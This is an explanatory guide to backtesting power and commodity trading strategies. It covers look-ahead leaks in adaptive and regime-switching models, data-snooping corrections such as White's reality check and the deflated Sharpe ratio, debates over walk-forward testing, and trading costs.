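An analyst who tries several starting dates for the test can find one that favours a preferred model. Hansen and Timmermann (2012) showed in *Choice of Sample Split in Out-of-Sample Forecast Evaluation* that this search makes standard tests produce false positives far too often. The risk is greatest when the test period is short. Long test periods also make real differences between models easier to detect.

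Being able to choose between even two test periods noticeably raises the chance of a false result. Suppose two models are equally accurate and the analyst can report either the last year or the last two years. Each test alone has a 5% chance of wrongly showing that the analyst's preferred model is better. The chance that at least one of them does so is about 8%, rather than almost 10%, because the two periods share a year.

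Rossi and Inoue (2012) studied the same problem for the length of the estimation window in *Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size*. Their method runs the comparison over a range of window lengths, takes the largest or the average test statistic, and applies a stricter threshold to account for the number of windows tried. Trying many windows also guards against the opposite error, missing a real difference because a single window was badly chosen.

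For a power price model, the simplest protection is to fix the first test day before seeing any results and to give a reason for the choice that is independent of those results. The switch on 1 October 2025 provides such a reason because the auction rules set the date.

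## How can a test flatter or penalise a strategy that adapts?

An adaptive strategy changes its parameters, model or positions as new results arrive. It is harder to test than a fixed model because the strategy should learn from results in the test period, while the analyst should not. Under Wright's no-touch rule, an analyst may not adjust the model after seeing a bad month. The strategy may still adjust itself if the code for doing so was written before the test began and uses only information that was public at the time.

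### Four kinds of adaptation

| Kind | What may change during the test period | What the analyst fixes beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled refitting | Parameters, on set dates | Refit dates, window length, candidate inputs and settings |
| Online updating | Parameters, after each new outcome | Update rule, size of each adjustment, amount of recent data reused |
| Regime switching | Probability of each regime, and the model or position that depends on it | Number of regimes, inputs, switching threshold, refit dates |
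| Reinforcement learning | Positions, and also the decision rule if it would keep learning in live use | Reward, inputs, learning rate, amount of experimentation |

Scheduled refitting re-estimates all the parameters from the current window. Online updating adjusts the existing parameters using the newest data, which usually takes less computing. *Electricity Price Forecasting* tests a mixture of the two on German prices. Each day's fit starts from the previous day's parameters and makes ten passes through a recent stretch of data, compared with 60 passes for the first fit. The error depended heavily on the length of that stretch, with an MAE of about 27 euros using only the newest day and 12.39 euros using the length chosen on validation data.

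A regime is a period during which prices behave similarly, such as a calm summer or a supply crisis. A switching strategy might trade normally in a calm regime and take smaller positions in a turbulent one.

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. An agent that runs a battery tries charging, discharging or waiting, receives the resulting profit as its reward, and shifts towards the actions that earned more. Agents usually make many passes through the training data, but they must go through the test period only once and in order, because on a second pass they would already have learned from the prices ahead.

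If the agent would stop learning before live use, the analyst freezes its decision rule and only its positions change. If it would keep learning, the rule may change too, but the recorded profit must then include the money it loses on experiments. (Replaying old prices also cannot show how the market would have reacted to the agent's own orders.)

### Equal retraining

Suppose an analyst compares a new adaptive model with an established one over a year of power prices. The table gives each model's mean absolute error (MAE) in euros, with and without daily updates.

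| | Fitted once, before the test | Updated every day |
|---|---|---|
| Established model | 20 | 15 |
| New model | 21 | 14 |

The adaptive version of the new model shows a gain of 6 euros over the fixed version of the established one. Five of those euros come from daily retraining, which any user of the established model could also do, and only one comes from the new model itself. Without updates, the new model does worse than the established one, so its advantage depends entirely on updating.

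*Electricity Price Forecasting* provides a real comparison of this kind, over two years of German prices ending in January 2025.

| Model | MAE, euros |
|---|---|
| New network, updated online | 12.39 |
| New network, refitted daily from scratch, number of passes tuned | 12.78 |
| New network, refitted daily from scratch, always 60 passes | 14.05 |
| Benchmark neural network, refitted daily | 13.95 |

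The online network beat the benchmark by 1.56 euros. Online updating accounts for 0.39 of that, and the other 1.17 come from differences such as the network's design. The non-adaptive version needs its own tuning, because a poor control can easily distort the result. If the study had compared online updating only with the 60-pass version in the third row, the benefit would have looked like 1.66 euros instead of 0.39.

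The measured advantage of adapting also depends on the test period. In a second test, on 2021 to early 2024, the online network's error was 6% below the benchmark network's before the energy crisis, 17% below it during the crisis and 31% below it in the year afterwards. The gap may have widened partly because the benchmark was refitting on one-year windows, which still contained many crisis prices in 2023. Online updating alone does not explain the gap, because a simpler regression-type model that also updated online had an error of 16.34 euros in that last year, close to the benchmark's 17.73 and well above the online network's 12.27.

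### Freezing a strategy that should adapt

The basic walk-forward procedure keeps the parameters fixed throughout each test block. This is realistic if the user would refit the model once per block length. If the user would update it every day, a 180-day block tests a different strategy from the one they would run.

The error from freezing a model is easy to calculate when prices drift steadily. Over a block of *B* days, a frozen model's parameters are on average (*B* − 1)/2 days older than those of a model updated daily, which is 14.5 days for a 30-day block and 89.5 days for a 180-day block. If the price level rises by 0.1 euros a day and the model has no recent prices among its inputs, freezing adds an average bias of about 1.5 euros in the short block and 9 euros in the long one. The analyst should either make the test blocks as short as the live refit interval or run the update rule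 inside them. The test also shouldn't update the model more often than live use allows, for instance when a risk department has to approve each new version and does so once a month.

More retraining does not always help. *Adaptive Online Learning with LSTM Networks for Energy Price Prediction* (Salihoglu, Ahmed and Asadi, 2025) compares three versions of one neural network that forecast day-ahead prices in northern California over about six months of 2024. The frozen version had an MAE of 7.76 dollars, and retraining the network from scratch every day raised it to 8.26. The third version tested a small update to the network's last layer each day and kept it only if it reduced the error on a separate validation day. It kept 91 of 167 updates and had the lowest MAE, 7.50.

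Selective updating gains 0.76 dollars over the retrained version and 0.26 over the frozen version. The second figure is the better measure of what adaptation added, because the frozen version was the stronger alternative. That figure is uncertain, however, because the average gain over the frozen version is 0.79 in the paper's significance test. Salihoglu and colleagues also describe their other benchmarks, such as gradient boosting, as static in one place and retrained daily in another, so a reader cannot tell whether they were compared on equal terms.

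Selective updating accepts or rejects each model update by checking it on the period immediately after the new data. A live user who updates the model with Monday's prices and checks it on Tuesday's can apply the result to Wednesday at the earliest. A backtest that scored Tuesday with the accepted update would be using the test day's prices to choose the parameters.

### Feedback that arrives too early

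An online strategy can learn from a result only once the result is public. *Unmix Drift* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore applies the same limit as purging at every update. If a model forecasts the next *H* periods, the newest forecast it can fully learn from is the one it made *H* periods ago. In energy markets, publication can add a further delay, so the backtest should select outcomes by publication time, as it does weather forecasts, and allow for the action margin.

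According to *Act Now* (2024), several earlier studies of online forecasting updated their models with outcomes that had not yet happened. Without this leak, updating online could make the forecasts worse.

Day-ahead prices cause little delay, because Monday's auction sets Tuesday's prices, but imbalance prices can cause a long one. Narajewski (2022), in *Probabilistic forecasting of German electricity imbalance prices*, could not use recent imbalance prices as inputs because they were published only once a month at the time. If each month's prices appear on the 15th of the following month, the newest price available on 14 March is from 31 January, 42 days earlier. By then, a backtest that updates the strategy every evening with that day's imbalance price has used six weeks of prices that a live trader did not have.

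Such a leak can make an unprofitable strategy look profitable. Suppose the imbalance price is above the day-ahead price on some days and below it on others, and each day has a 70% chance of repeating the previous day's direction. A trader bets that the last known direction will hold on the delivery day.

| Newest direction the trader knows | Correct bets |
|---|---|
| One day before delivery | 70% |
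| Two days before delivery | 58% |
| Two weeks or more before delivery | 50% |

A trader who bids on Tuesday morning for Wednesday does not yet have Tuesday's full result. The true success rate is therefore 58% even if imbalance prices are published immediately, and 50%, no better than guessing, if they are published monthly. A backtest that uses the previous day's imbalance price for each delivery day shows 70%.

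A strategy can respond to new conditions before the outcomes are known, because its inputs arrive first. Li and colleagues propose a method that compares the current inputs with data from the latest period with complete outcomes, and adjusts the model's parameters according to the difference. A power price model could likewise react to an unusual wind forecast on the morning it comes out.

### Regimes labelled with hindsight

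A common tool for regime switching is the hidden Markov model. It assumes that the market moves between a few regimes that nobody can observe directly, and it estimates the probability of each regime from the data. *Estimation of Markovian-regime-switching models with independent regimes* (2019) gives formulas for three versions of this probability:

- The prediction probability for a day uses data up to the day before.
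- The filtered probability also uses the day itself.
- The smoothed probability uses the whole series, including all later days.

Software often returns smoothed regime probabilities along with filtered ones. The smoothed ones look the most convincing on a chart because they change cleanly at the start of each crisis. They are suitable for describing history, but a backtest that trades on them uses data that wasn't available at the time of each trade.

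Suppose large price moves occur on 60% of days in a turbulent regime and on 10% of days in a calm one, and that either regime has a 95% chance of continuing to the next day. On Sunday evening the model puts the probability of turbulence at 10%. The prediction for Monday is

$$0.10 \times 0.95 + 0.90 \times 0.05 = 0.14$$

Monday then brings a large move, which raises the filtered probability to

$$\frac{0.14 \times 0.6}{0.14 \times 0.6 + 0.86 \times 0.1} = 0.49$$

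Large moves also follow on Tuesday and Wednesday. The table shows each day's probability of turbulence, with the smoothed version calculated on Wednesday evening.

| Day | Prediction | Filtered | Smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 14% | 49% | 92% |
| Tuesday | 49% | 85% | 96% |
| Wednesday | 82% | 96% | 96% |

A rule that stops trading when the probability exceeds 50% would stop on Wednesday in live trading. In a backtest with smoothed probabilities, the same rule stops on Monday and avoids the first two days of the crisis.

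Filtered probabilities still leak future information if the regime model's parameters or scaling come from the whole evaluation period, as Lee (2026) points out in *Source Exclusion in Regime-Gated Forecasting*. In the example, the 60%, 10% and 95% would then reflect crises that had not happened yet. Lee re-estimates the regime model, the scaling and the forecasting equation at each refit from strictly earlier data. Between refits, new observations update only the regime probabilities.

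Lee applied this to share returns, where an earlier preprint had reported a relationship between two groups of shares that varied with the regime. In the time-ordered test on 2010 to 2024, adding one group's past returns made forecasts of the other worse, whether or not the model used regimes. Lee does not identify what went wrong in the earlier work, so the result does not measure the damage from defining regimes in hindsight.

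The same study describes a subtler problem with measuring what an input contributes. An analyst testing whether gas prices improve a power price model might remove them from the forecasting equation but leave them in the regime model, where they still affect the forecast. In Lee's tests on shares, removing an input from the equation alone and removing it everywhere led to opposite conclusions about its value in 42 of 240 comparisons.

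### Learning from past forecasts

Some strategies correct a forecasting model's output without changing the model. *Towards Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasts for Events of Interest via Outcome-Conditional Recalibration* (Wessel and Allen, 2026) does this for German day-ahead prices in 2019 and 2020. Its neural network forecasts a probability distribution for each hour's price. Such forecasts are calibrated if the price falls below the 10% point about 10% of the time, the 20% point about 20% of the time, and so on.

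They retrain the network weekly on about four years of data. Each week they also compare its forecasts from the previous 182 days with the actual prices, and use any systematic error to correct the following week's forecasts. The corrections rely only on forecasts that the network made before it had trained on the prices in question. Overfitting makes errors on the training data too small, so corrections based on those errors would produce ranges that are too narrow. Day-ahead prices are published before delivery, so the errors are also known in time to make the corrections.

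Their method makes separate corrections for negative prices and for four ranges of other prices. It cut the calibration error for negative prices from 0.061 to 0.005, while a single ordinary correction for all prices left it at 0.064. But the average forecast error was slightly higher, at 2.70 euros instead of 2.65, on a measure that extends the MAE to probability forecasts. The corrections for negative prices are also based on little data. About 3.4% of hours had negative prices in 2020, so a 182-day window contains roughly 150 such hours, many from the same few windy or sunny days.

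### A wind farm that refits every week

In their wind-farm study, Heiser and colleagues combine weekly refitting with a rule for when to avoid a risky trade. They tested this combination in western Denmark and in the joint German and Luxembourg price area, with and without an electrolyser of half the wind farm's capacity. They kept all parameters and settings fixed during each of the 22 test weeks.

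The trader sells a quantity *q* in the day-ahead auction at price *D*. The wind farm then produces *W*, and the difference settles at the imbalance price *I*. The profit is

$$Dq + I(W - q) = (D - I)\,q + IW$$

With perfect knowledge of prices, the trader would sell as much as possible when the day-ahead price *D* is above the imbalance price *I*, and nothing when it is below. Suppose the forecast and output are both 4 megawatt-hours and the day-ahead price is 60 euros per megawatt-hour. Selling the maximum of 7.2 megawatt-hours instead of 4 gains 64 euros if the imbalance price is 40, but loses 128 euros if it is 100.

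The trader therefore departs from the forecast only when a classifier is confident enough about which price will be higher. A linear rule then sets the size of the deviation, with separate coefficients for selling more and selling less. Heiser and colleagues fit these rules to balance average profit across all hours against average profit in the worst 5% of hours. The table compares the resulting strategy with three alternatives for the Danish wind farm with an electrolyser.

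| Alternative strategy | Adaptive strategy's mean profit | Its average in the worst 5% of hours |
|---|---|---|
| Always sell the forecast output | 7% higher | 19% worse |
| One linear rule without the classifier | 4% higher | 51% worse |
| Same classifier, but always sell the maximum or minimum | 3% lower | 86% better |

The 7% gain adds about 15 euros an hour to the 223 that the trader earns by selling the forecast. The strategy departed from the forecast in 39% of hours and chose the right direction in almost exactly half of them. Averaged over all hours, the right choices gained about 42 euros an hour and the wrong ones lost about 26. The strategy made money because its wins were larger than its losses, so a few hours with extreme imbalance prices could have changed the result considerably.

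These results rely on the operator's perfect foresight of the imbalance price and wind output when running the electrolyser. If the electrolyser consumes *e* and its hydrogen sells for *R*(*e*), the profit becomes

$$(D - I)\,q + IW + \left[R(e) - Ie\right]$$

The operator's decision affects only the term in square brackets, which contains neither the wind output nor the quantity sold in the auction. In this model, then, knowing the wind output brings no advantage, and a wrong price forecast costs the same number of euros under either bidding strategy. Perfect foresight inflates the profits of both strategies but does not create the 15-euro difference between them.

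Assuming perfect foresight of imbalance prices exaggerates the value of the Danish wind farm's electrolyser. Heiser and colleagues kept the bids and wind output unchanged and made the imbalance price forecast worse. With perfect foresight, the wind farm earned 238.3 euros an hour with the electrolyser and 219.9 without it. The advantage disappeared at a forecast MAE of 46 euros if the errors were random, and at 60 euros if they were concentrated in sudden price moves. When the operator expected the previous hour's price to repeat, the MAE was 61.7 euros and the profit fell to 215.8 euros an hour, less than the wind farm earned alone.

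The study also assumes that the trader foresees negative day-ahead prices and, in those hours, either sells nothing or buys power for the electrolyser. This assumption matters less because every strategy in the comparison has the same advantage, and a live trader could get much the same result by attaching price limits to the orders.

The gains over selling the forecast varied widely from week to week, largely in line with distribution drift. For each week, Heiser and colleagues measured how far the inputs and price differences in the test data had moved from those in the training data. In weeks with little drift, the gain with an electrolyser reached about 75% in Denmark and more than 100% in Germany. The wind farm alone rarely gained more than 30%. The gains shrank as drift increased, and in the weeks with the most drift they vanished or became losses. In one such week, the Danish wind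 farm without an electrolyser earned almost nothing, although it would have made money by selling the forecast.

A trader could not have used this measure to avoid trading in the bad weeks, because it includes the test week's own prices. A backtest that skipped the weeks with high drift would have the same flaw as one that trades on smoothed regime probabilities. Heiser and colleagues suggest a version that a trader could calculate before bidding, but they leave testing it to future work. It would compare only the inputs with the training data and fall back on the forecast when the inputs look unfamiliar. It would miss any week in which the inputs looked normal but their relationship with the imbalance price had changed.

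## What happens when many strategies are tried on the same history?

A walk-forward test keeps future prices out of each run, but an analyst can still repeat the test many times on the same history. Suppose an analyst tests a rule for trading gas futures, dislikes the result, changes the threshold at which the rule buys, and tests it again on the same years. After 100 runs, the analyst keeps the most profitable variant. Each run fitted its parameters only on earlier data, but the analyst chose the variant using the test results, so the test period served as training data for that choice.

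White (2000), in *A Reality Check for Data Snooping*, calls this reuse of the same history data snooping and considers it practically unavoidable with time series, because there is usually only one history to study. As with tuning, choosing among strategies does no harm if the code makes the choice in every round using only the validation period. If the analyst instead compares the joined records of 100 strategies and reports the best, the reported figure includes the luck that helped that strategy rank first.

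In *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning*, Nikolopoulos (2026) simulated strategies with no skill and measured each result in standard errors, ignoring its sign. The best of 100 strategies averaged 2.79 on the data used to choose it and 0.82 on separate data. A single strategy, with no search, averaged 0.81 and 0.77 respectively.

### The best of many strategies without skill

Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, work out how large this luck is for the Sharpe ratio. If returns are independent and normally distributed, an annual Sharpe ratio estimated from *y* years has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{y}$. A strategy with a true ratio of zero will usually show something between −1 and 1 after one year, and between −0.5 and 0.5 after four. The highest ratio among *N* independent strategies of this kind is, on average,

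$$E[\max] \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{y}}\left[(1-\gamma)\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)+\gamma\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac{1}{Ne}\right)\right]$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability *p*, γ is about 0.577 and *e* is about 2.718. The table gives exact values, which are slightly lower than the approximation when *N* is small (1.54 instead of 1.57 for ten strategies over one year).

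| Independent strategies without skill | 1 year | 2 years | 4 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 0.77 | 0.49 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 1.25 | 0.79 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.29 | 1.62 | 1.02 |

The best of 100 worthless strategies tested on the same four years of history should be expected to have a Sharpe ratio of 1.25, which would interest many trading desks. Recording profits every quarter-hour instead of every day does not make the ratio more reliable, because its standard error depends on the number of years and hardly at all on the number of returns per year.

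Solving the formula for *y* gives the length of history at which the best of several strategies without skill is expected to show a chosen Sharpe ratio. With 45 independent variants and five years of data, the expected best ratio is 1. If an analyst could test on all 14 months of European 15-minute auction prices, five such variants would give an expected best of about 1.1.

### Variants that resemble one another

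The strategies tried in a real search are rarely independent. A rule that buys gas when the price is above its 50-day average and one that uses 55 days hold the same position on most days. If every pair of variants has the same correlation ρ, the expected best Sharpe ratio is the value for independent strategies multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. With a correlation of 0.9, the expected best of 100 variants after one year is about 0.8 instead of 2.5.

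However, the luck that all the variants share remains. If gas happened to trend that year, all 100 trend-following rules will look good. In this example the shared part of the result has a standard deviation of 0.95, so finding that nearly all settings were profitable is weaker evidence than it sounds.

Nikolopoulos summarises the overlap in an effective number of strategies,

$$K_{\text{eff}} = \frac{K^2}{\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\rho_{ij}^2}$$

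where *K* is the number the analyst tried and $\rho_{ij}$ is the correlation between the results of strategies *i* and *j*. In a simulation with 500 strategies in ten groups of near-copies, the effective number came out at about 10. The best result averaged 1.90 standard errors, compared with 3.26 for 500 independent strategies. The summary works less well when all the strategies form one loose group, as Nikolopoulos acknowledges. For the 100 gas rules with a correlation of 0.9 it gives 1.2, which would imply almost no inflation, although the true figure is 0.8.

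### White's reality check and Hansen's refinement

The reality check tests whether the best of many strategies beats a benchmark by more than luck would explain. (The Diebold–Mariano test, by contrast, compares two forecasts that the analyst picked beforehand.) For each strategy *k* the analyst needs a daily series of its advantage over the benchmark, in profit or in forecast error. The lecture slides in *AFE Week 4 handout* give the steps:

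1. Average each strategy's daily advantage, giving $\bar d_k$, and note the largest average.
2. Build an artificial history by drawing blocks of consecutive days at random from the real one, using the same days for every strategy.
3. In the artificial history, compute each strategy's average $\bar d^{*}_k$, subtract its real average, and note the largest difference.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 *B* times, for example 1,000.
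5. The p-value is the share of artificial histories whose largest difference exceeds the real largest average:

$$p = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\mathbf{1}\left[\max_k\left(\bar d^{*}_{k,b}-\bar d_k\right) > \max_k \bar d_k\right]$$

Each artificial history uses the same days for every strategy, so it keeps the correlations between strategies, and the analyst does not have to estimate an effective number of independent strategies. However, the method assumes that the strategies' advantages behave in much the same way throughout the test, which can fail when the test includes a year like 2022.

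The subtraction in step 3 treats every strategy as exactly as good as the benchmark, even those that plainly lose money. Adding bad strategies to the list therefore makes the test harder to pass. If the strategies are independent and have equal variance, the best of 100 has to be about 3.3 standard errors above the benchmark to be significant at the 5% level. Adding 900 hopeless strategies raises that threshold to about 3.9.

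Hansen's refinement, published in 2005 as the test for superior predictive ability, divides each strategy's advantage by its standard error, so that one very volatile strategy cannot dominate the maximum. It also stops treating a strategy as equal to the benchmark if it trails the benchmark by more than $\sqrt{2\ln\ln n}$ standard errors, where *n* is the number of days. For 1,000 days, that limit is about two standard errors.

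Both tests can miss real skill. Song (2013) re-examined the 3,654 methods of forecasting share prices that White had considered, using data from 2003 to 2008, and got noticeably lower p-values with a hybrid test designed to have more power. A high p-value from the older tests may therefore mean only that the evidence is weak. The model confidence set keeps every model that the data cannot rule out as the best. *How hard is it to pick the right model?* tried it on a simple trading problem and found that it was not robust to multiple testing.

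Guida cites work by Szakmary, Shen and Sharma in which moving-average rules tested in 28 commodity markets remained profitable after allowing for trading costs and data snooping.

### The deflated Sharpe ratio

Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, compare the winner with the Sharpe ratio that luck would be expected to produce, instead of with zero. They also correct for returns that are not normally distributed. *Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (2018) gives the threshold as

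$$SR_0 = \sqrt{V}\left[(1-\gamma)\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)+\gamma\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac{1}{Ne}\right)\right]$$

where *V* is the variance of the Sharpe ratios across the trials and *N* is the number of independent trials. The deflated ratio is then

$$DSR = \Phi\!\left(\frac{(SR - SR_0)\sqrt{T-1}}{\sqrt{1-g_3\,SR+\frac{g_4-1}{4}SR^2}}\right)$$

Here *SR* is the winner's daily Sharpe ratio, not annualised, and *T* is the number of daily returns. The skewness $g_3$ is negative for a strategy with occasional large losses. The kurtosis $g_4$ is 3 for normally distributed returns and higher when extreme returns are more common.

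Suppose a gas trading strategy has an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.8 over four years (1,008 trading days), the best result from 100 independent trials. If the trials' annual ratios have a standard deviation of 0.5, the threshold, which is the highest ratio expected from luck alone, is about 1.27.

| Calculation | Result |
|---|---|
| Ignoring the other 99 trials, normal returns | 99.98% |
| Counting 100 trials, normal returns | 86% |
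| Counting 100 trials, skewness −2, kurtosis 20 | 83% |
| Admitting to only ten trials, normal returns | 98% |

The strategy fails the usual 95% requirement if the analyst reports every trial, but passes if the analyst leaves out 90 of them.

A deflated Sharpe ratio of 86% means that a strategy whose true Sharpe ratio equalled the threshold would, 86% of the time, have a lower measured ratio than the one observed. *Deflated Sharpe Ratio* wrongly describes this figure as the probability that the true ratio is positive. The probability that the strategy has skill also depends on how common skill was among the candidates. López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd, in *How to Use the Sharpe Ratio*, list this confusion among five common errors, along with the failure to adjust for multiple testing.

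### The probability of backtest overfitting

Another approach is to check whether picking the past winner is any use at all. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, define that probability as the chance that the variant with the best results in one part of the data ranks below the median of all the variants in the rest. They estimate it as follows:

1. Put the daily profits of every variant into a table, with one column per variant and one row per day.
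2. Cut the rows into an even number of equal blocks, usually 16.
3. Take half of the blocks and find the variant with the highest Sharpe ratio in them.
4. Rank that variant against all the others in the remaining blocks.
5. Repeat for every way of choosing half of the blocks. With 16 blocks there are 12,870.

The estimate is the share of these splits in which the winner lands in the bottom half. A variant picked at random would land there about half the time.

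They tested it on a random walk of 1,000 daily prices, about four years, in which no rule can have skill. A search over 8,800 monthly trading rules, which varied the entry day, holding period, stop-loss and direction, found one with a Sharpe ratio of 1.27. That is close to the best ratio expected from 100 independent strategies, which suggests that the 8,800 rules overlapped heavily. The estimated probability of overfitting was 55%, and the rules that did best in one half of the data had negative Sharpe ratios in the other half 53% of the time. They then added a real effect to the first five trading days of each month. The best rule's Sharpe ratio was 1.54, not much higher than before, but the estimated probability of overfitting fell to 13%.

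Each column can hold the profits from one variant's walk-forward run. The splits then break the time order only when comparing variants, because each variant's profits still come from models fitted on past data. An analyst can therefore estimate overfitting without giving up the walk-forward test.

A low probability of overfitting does not rule out leaks or unrealistic costs, because these affect both halves of the data alike. The probability can also be high even when the strategies are useful, because the rankings of 50 equally good variants will change at random between the halves. Bailey and colleagues also warn against searching for the strategy with the lowest probability of overfitting, because that search would itself overfit.

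### The dispute over walk-forward testing

Marcos López de Prado, a co-author of all three of these 2014 papers, also objects to walk-forward testing itself. It tests a model on a single historical path, so the result depends on the order in which events occurred. An analyst can easily overfit by rerunning the test until some variant does well. The earliest decisions also rest on much less data than the later ones, at least with an expanding window.

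His alternative, from 2017, is combinatorial purged cross-validation. The analyst divides the history into *N* groups, tests on *k* of them, fits on the others after purging and an embargo, and repeats this for every possible choice of test groups. With the six years from 2019 to 2024 as groups and two test years at a time, there are 15 splits. Each year is a test year in five of them, which is enough to assemble five complete test histories. In general,

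$$\text{number of test histories} = \frac{k}{N}\binom{N}{k}$$

The analyst gets a range of Sharpe ratios instead of one, and almost every model has a long estimation sample.

Arian, Norouzi and Seco (2024) compared validation methods on simulated prices, whose true process is known, and found that the combinatorial method limited overfitting better than walk-forward testing did. Deep, Deep and Lamptey (2025) report that result in *Interpretable Hypothesis-Driven Trading*, but still call walk-forward the industry standard for realistic simulation and use it for their own test. Their choice reflects a different purpose more than disagreement with the result. Nikolopoulos responds more directly to the charge that walk-forward testing is easy to overfit, arguing that a strategy without skill will still perform at the level of chance in a walk-forward test, however many variants were tried before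 it, provided the analyst chose the strategy on other data.

The five histories are also less varied than they look, since all of them contain the same six years of prices. A rule with nothing to estimate, such as charging a battery at 03:00 and discharging it at 19:00, does not depend on training data, so its profit in any given year is the same in all five histories. The spread between histories measures how much the fitted model depends on its training data, but does not show what would have happened in a different energy crisis.

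Training on later data is the larger problem for energy. Of the 15 splits, only the one that tests 2023 and 2024 trains entirely on earlier years. Training on later data does little harm in a simulation whose rules stay the same, but if a market changes its auction products or its balancing method, the model learns from rules that did not exist in the test period. A strategy that updates itself every day is harder still to fit into the scheme, because it needs an unbroken history to learn from.

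Only a walk-forward test uses data in the order a trader would have received it, and it better estimates what the trader would have earned. The combinatorial method is useful earlier, for discarding variants that depend on one lucky stretch of training data. Neither method prevents the bias that comes from trying many variants, since an analyst can run 100 of them through either test and keep the best.

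### Choices that nobody records

All the corrections need to know what the analyst tried. Nikolopoulos objects that in machine learning the number of trials is often implicit, or hidden inside a search that adapts as it goes. An analyst might report "ten thresholds tested" after looking at three national power markets, four starting dates and five sets of inputs. That makes 600 combinations. Over four years the expected best of ten independent strategies without skill is about 0.8, and the expected best of 600 is about 1.5. (Overlap between the combinations would lower both figures.)

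Researchers testing commodity strategies have many settings to choose from. Bailey and colleagues count at least five adjustable numbers in the moving-average rules popular with commodity trading advisers: two averaging lengths, an entry threshold, an exit threshold and a stop-loss. Trying ten values for each of the five gives 100,000 variants for a single contract. Guida's study of 41 futures uses eight forecast horizons and nine families of inputs. It combines the models for all eight horizons instead of reporting only the best one, which avoids selecting a horizon by its results.

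It is harder to keep hindsight out of the choice of inputs. One of Guida's nine families is basis momentum, the difference between the recent returns of the nearest futures contract and the next one. Researchers introduced it in 2019, using returns from years that Guida's 30-year history also covers. Even if the model is fitted in strict time order, a trader in 2005 had no published research suggesting that input. Anyone who designs a power strategy today also has hindsight, because they remember what happened to prices in 2022.

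Whole studies also go unpublished, because researchers and journals prefer positive results. Deep and colleagues cite two studies of shares. In one, returns on 97 published predictors were 26% lower outside the original sample and 58% lower after publication. The 58% drop was partly due to traders beginning to use the predictors. In the other, a replication of 452 published patterns, 65% failed an ordinary significance test and 82% failed after an adjustment for multiple testing. Deep and colleagues published their own walk-forward test although its result was not statistically significant, with a Sharpe ratio of 0.33 and a p-value of 0.34 on 100 American shares over 34 test periods.

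The practical remedy is to have the software automatically log the settings, data version, dates and daily profits of every run, including those that the analyst stopped early or discarded. Daily profits are included because the reality check and the probability of overfitting are both calculated from the full series. Bailey and colleagues make an exception for optimisers that search step by step, for which only the final strategy from each search belongs in the table.

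The random-walk check for leaks can also cover the search, without a count of trials. Nikolopoulos runs the entire automated procedure, including the search, on artificial series and records the walk-forward result of each winning strategy. This covers every choice the code makes, but not the choices a person made after looking at a chart.

### A final period, opened once

The analyst can also set aside the most recent period and develop the strategy without it. After fixing every setting and update rule, the analyst tests the strategy once on that period and reports the result, whatever it is.

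Bailey and colleagues are sceptical of reserving a final period for testing. The data are often public, so the researcher may have seen them, and in any case remembers roughly what happened. Reserving the final period removes the recent data that would have been most useful for designing the strategy. They also object that the method doesn't account for how many variants the researcher tried. This objection seems to contradict Nikolopoulos's finding that earlier trials don't affect a separate test.

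If one strategy without skill reaches the final period, it has a 5% chance of passing a test at the 5% level, however long the search was. If the analyst tests ten such strategies and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 40%. A long search can also mean that most strategies reaching the final period are weak. Suppose that period lasts one year, and one in ten of the strategies tested on it has a true Sharpe ratio of 1 while the rest have zero. A strategy needs a measured ratio of about 1.64 to pass. Skilled strategies reach that 26% of the time and unskilled ones 5% of the time, so only 37% of those that pass have any skill.

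A four-year final period would raise the skilled strategies' chance of passing to 64%, but few power markets have kept the same rules long enough for a tester to set aside four years of data.

Testing on data that do not exist yet avoids the problem of memory. Bailey and colleagues praise Leinweber and Sisk, who presented a strategy at a conference and announced that they would publish its results on new data six months later. Six months is too short to establish a Sharpe ratio, because the standard error would be about 1.4. Forecast accuracy can be measured in less time, because every day provides a full set of prices to score. The six-window average of 2018 passed such a test on prices from 2021 to 2024.

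## Does a profitable backtest survive real trading conditions?

A walk-forward test can reproduce the forecasts a model would have made on past days. To calculate profits from those forecasts, the analyst must also assume the prices and volumes at which the strategy's orders would have been filled. These assumptions can change the calculated profit by more than a better forecast would.

### Costs between the forecast and the profit

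Continuous markets have no single price. Anyone who wants to trade immediately buys at the lowest price a seller will accept (the ask) and sells at the highest price a buyer has offered (the bid). If the bid is 49 euros and the ask is 51, a backtest that buys and sells at 50 leaves out a cost of 1 euro per megawatt-hour on every trade.

The best offer may also cover only part of an order. In *High-frequency intraday trading for battery storages*, Schaurecker, Wozabal and colleagues (2025) give the example of a trader who wants 30 megawatt-hours when the cheapest seller offers 22 at 37 euros per megawatt-hour and the next asks 45. The trader buys the remaining 8 at 45 euros, which brings the average to 39.13 euros. A backtest that fills the whole order at 37 euros understates the price by 2.13 euros per megawatt-hour. Volume is scarcest long before delivery. In Germany in 2021, a delivery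 hour typically attracted only a handful of orders when trading opened.

Small costs add up if a strategy trades often. Hornek, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Battery Energy Storage in the Continuous Intraday Market*, simulated a German battery with 1 megawatt of power and 1 megawatt-hour of capacity. It earned 146,237 euros in 2023, before fees and bid–ask spreads. Each day it traded enough energy for 24 full cycles of charging and discharging but physically completed about seven, because it kept reversing earlier trades. Its trades therefore came to about 17,500 megawatt-hours over the year. An exchange fee of 0.09 euros per megawatt-hour, the figure Hirsch and colleagues use, would cost about 1,600 euros. But losing 1 euro per megawatt-hour to the bid–ask spread would cost 17,500 euros, or 12% of the profit.

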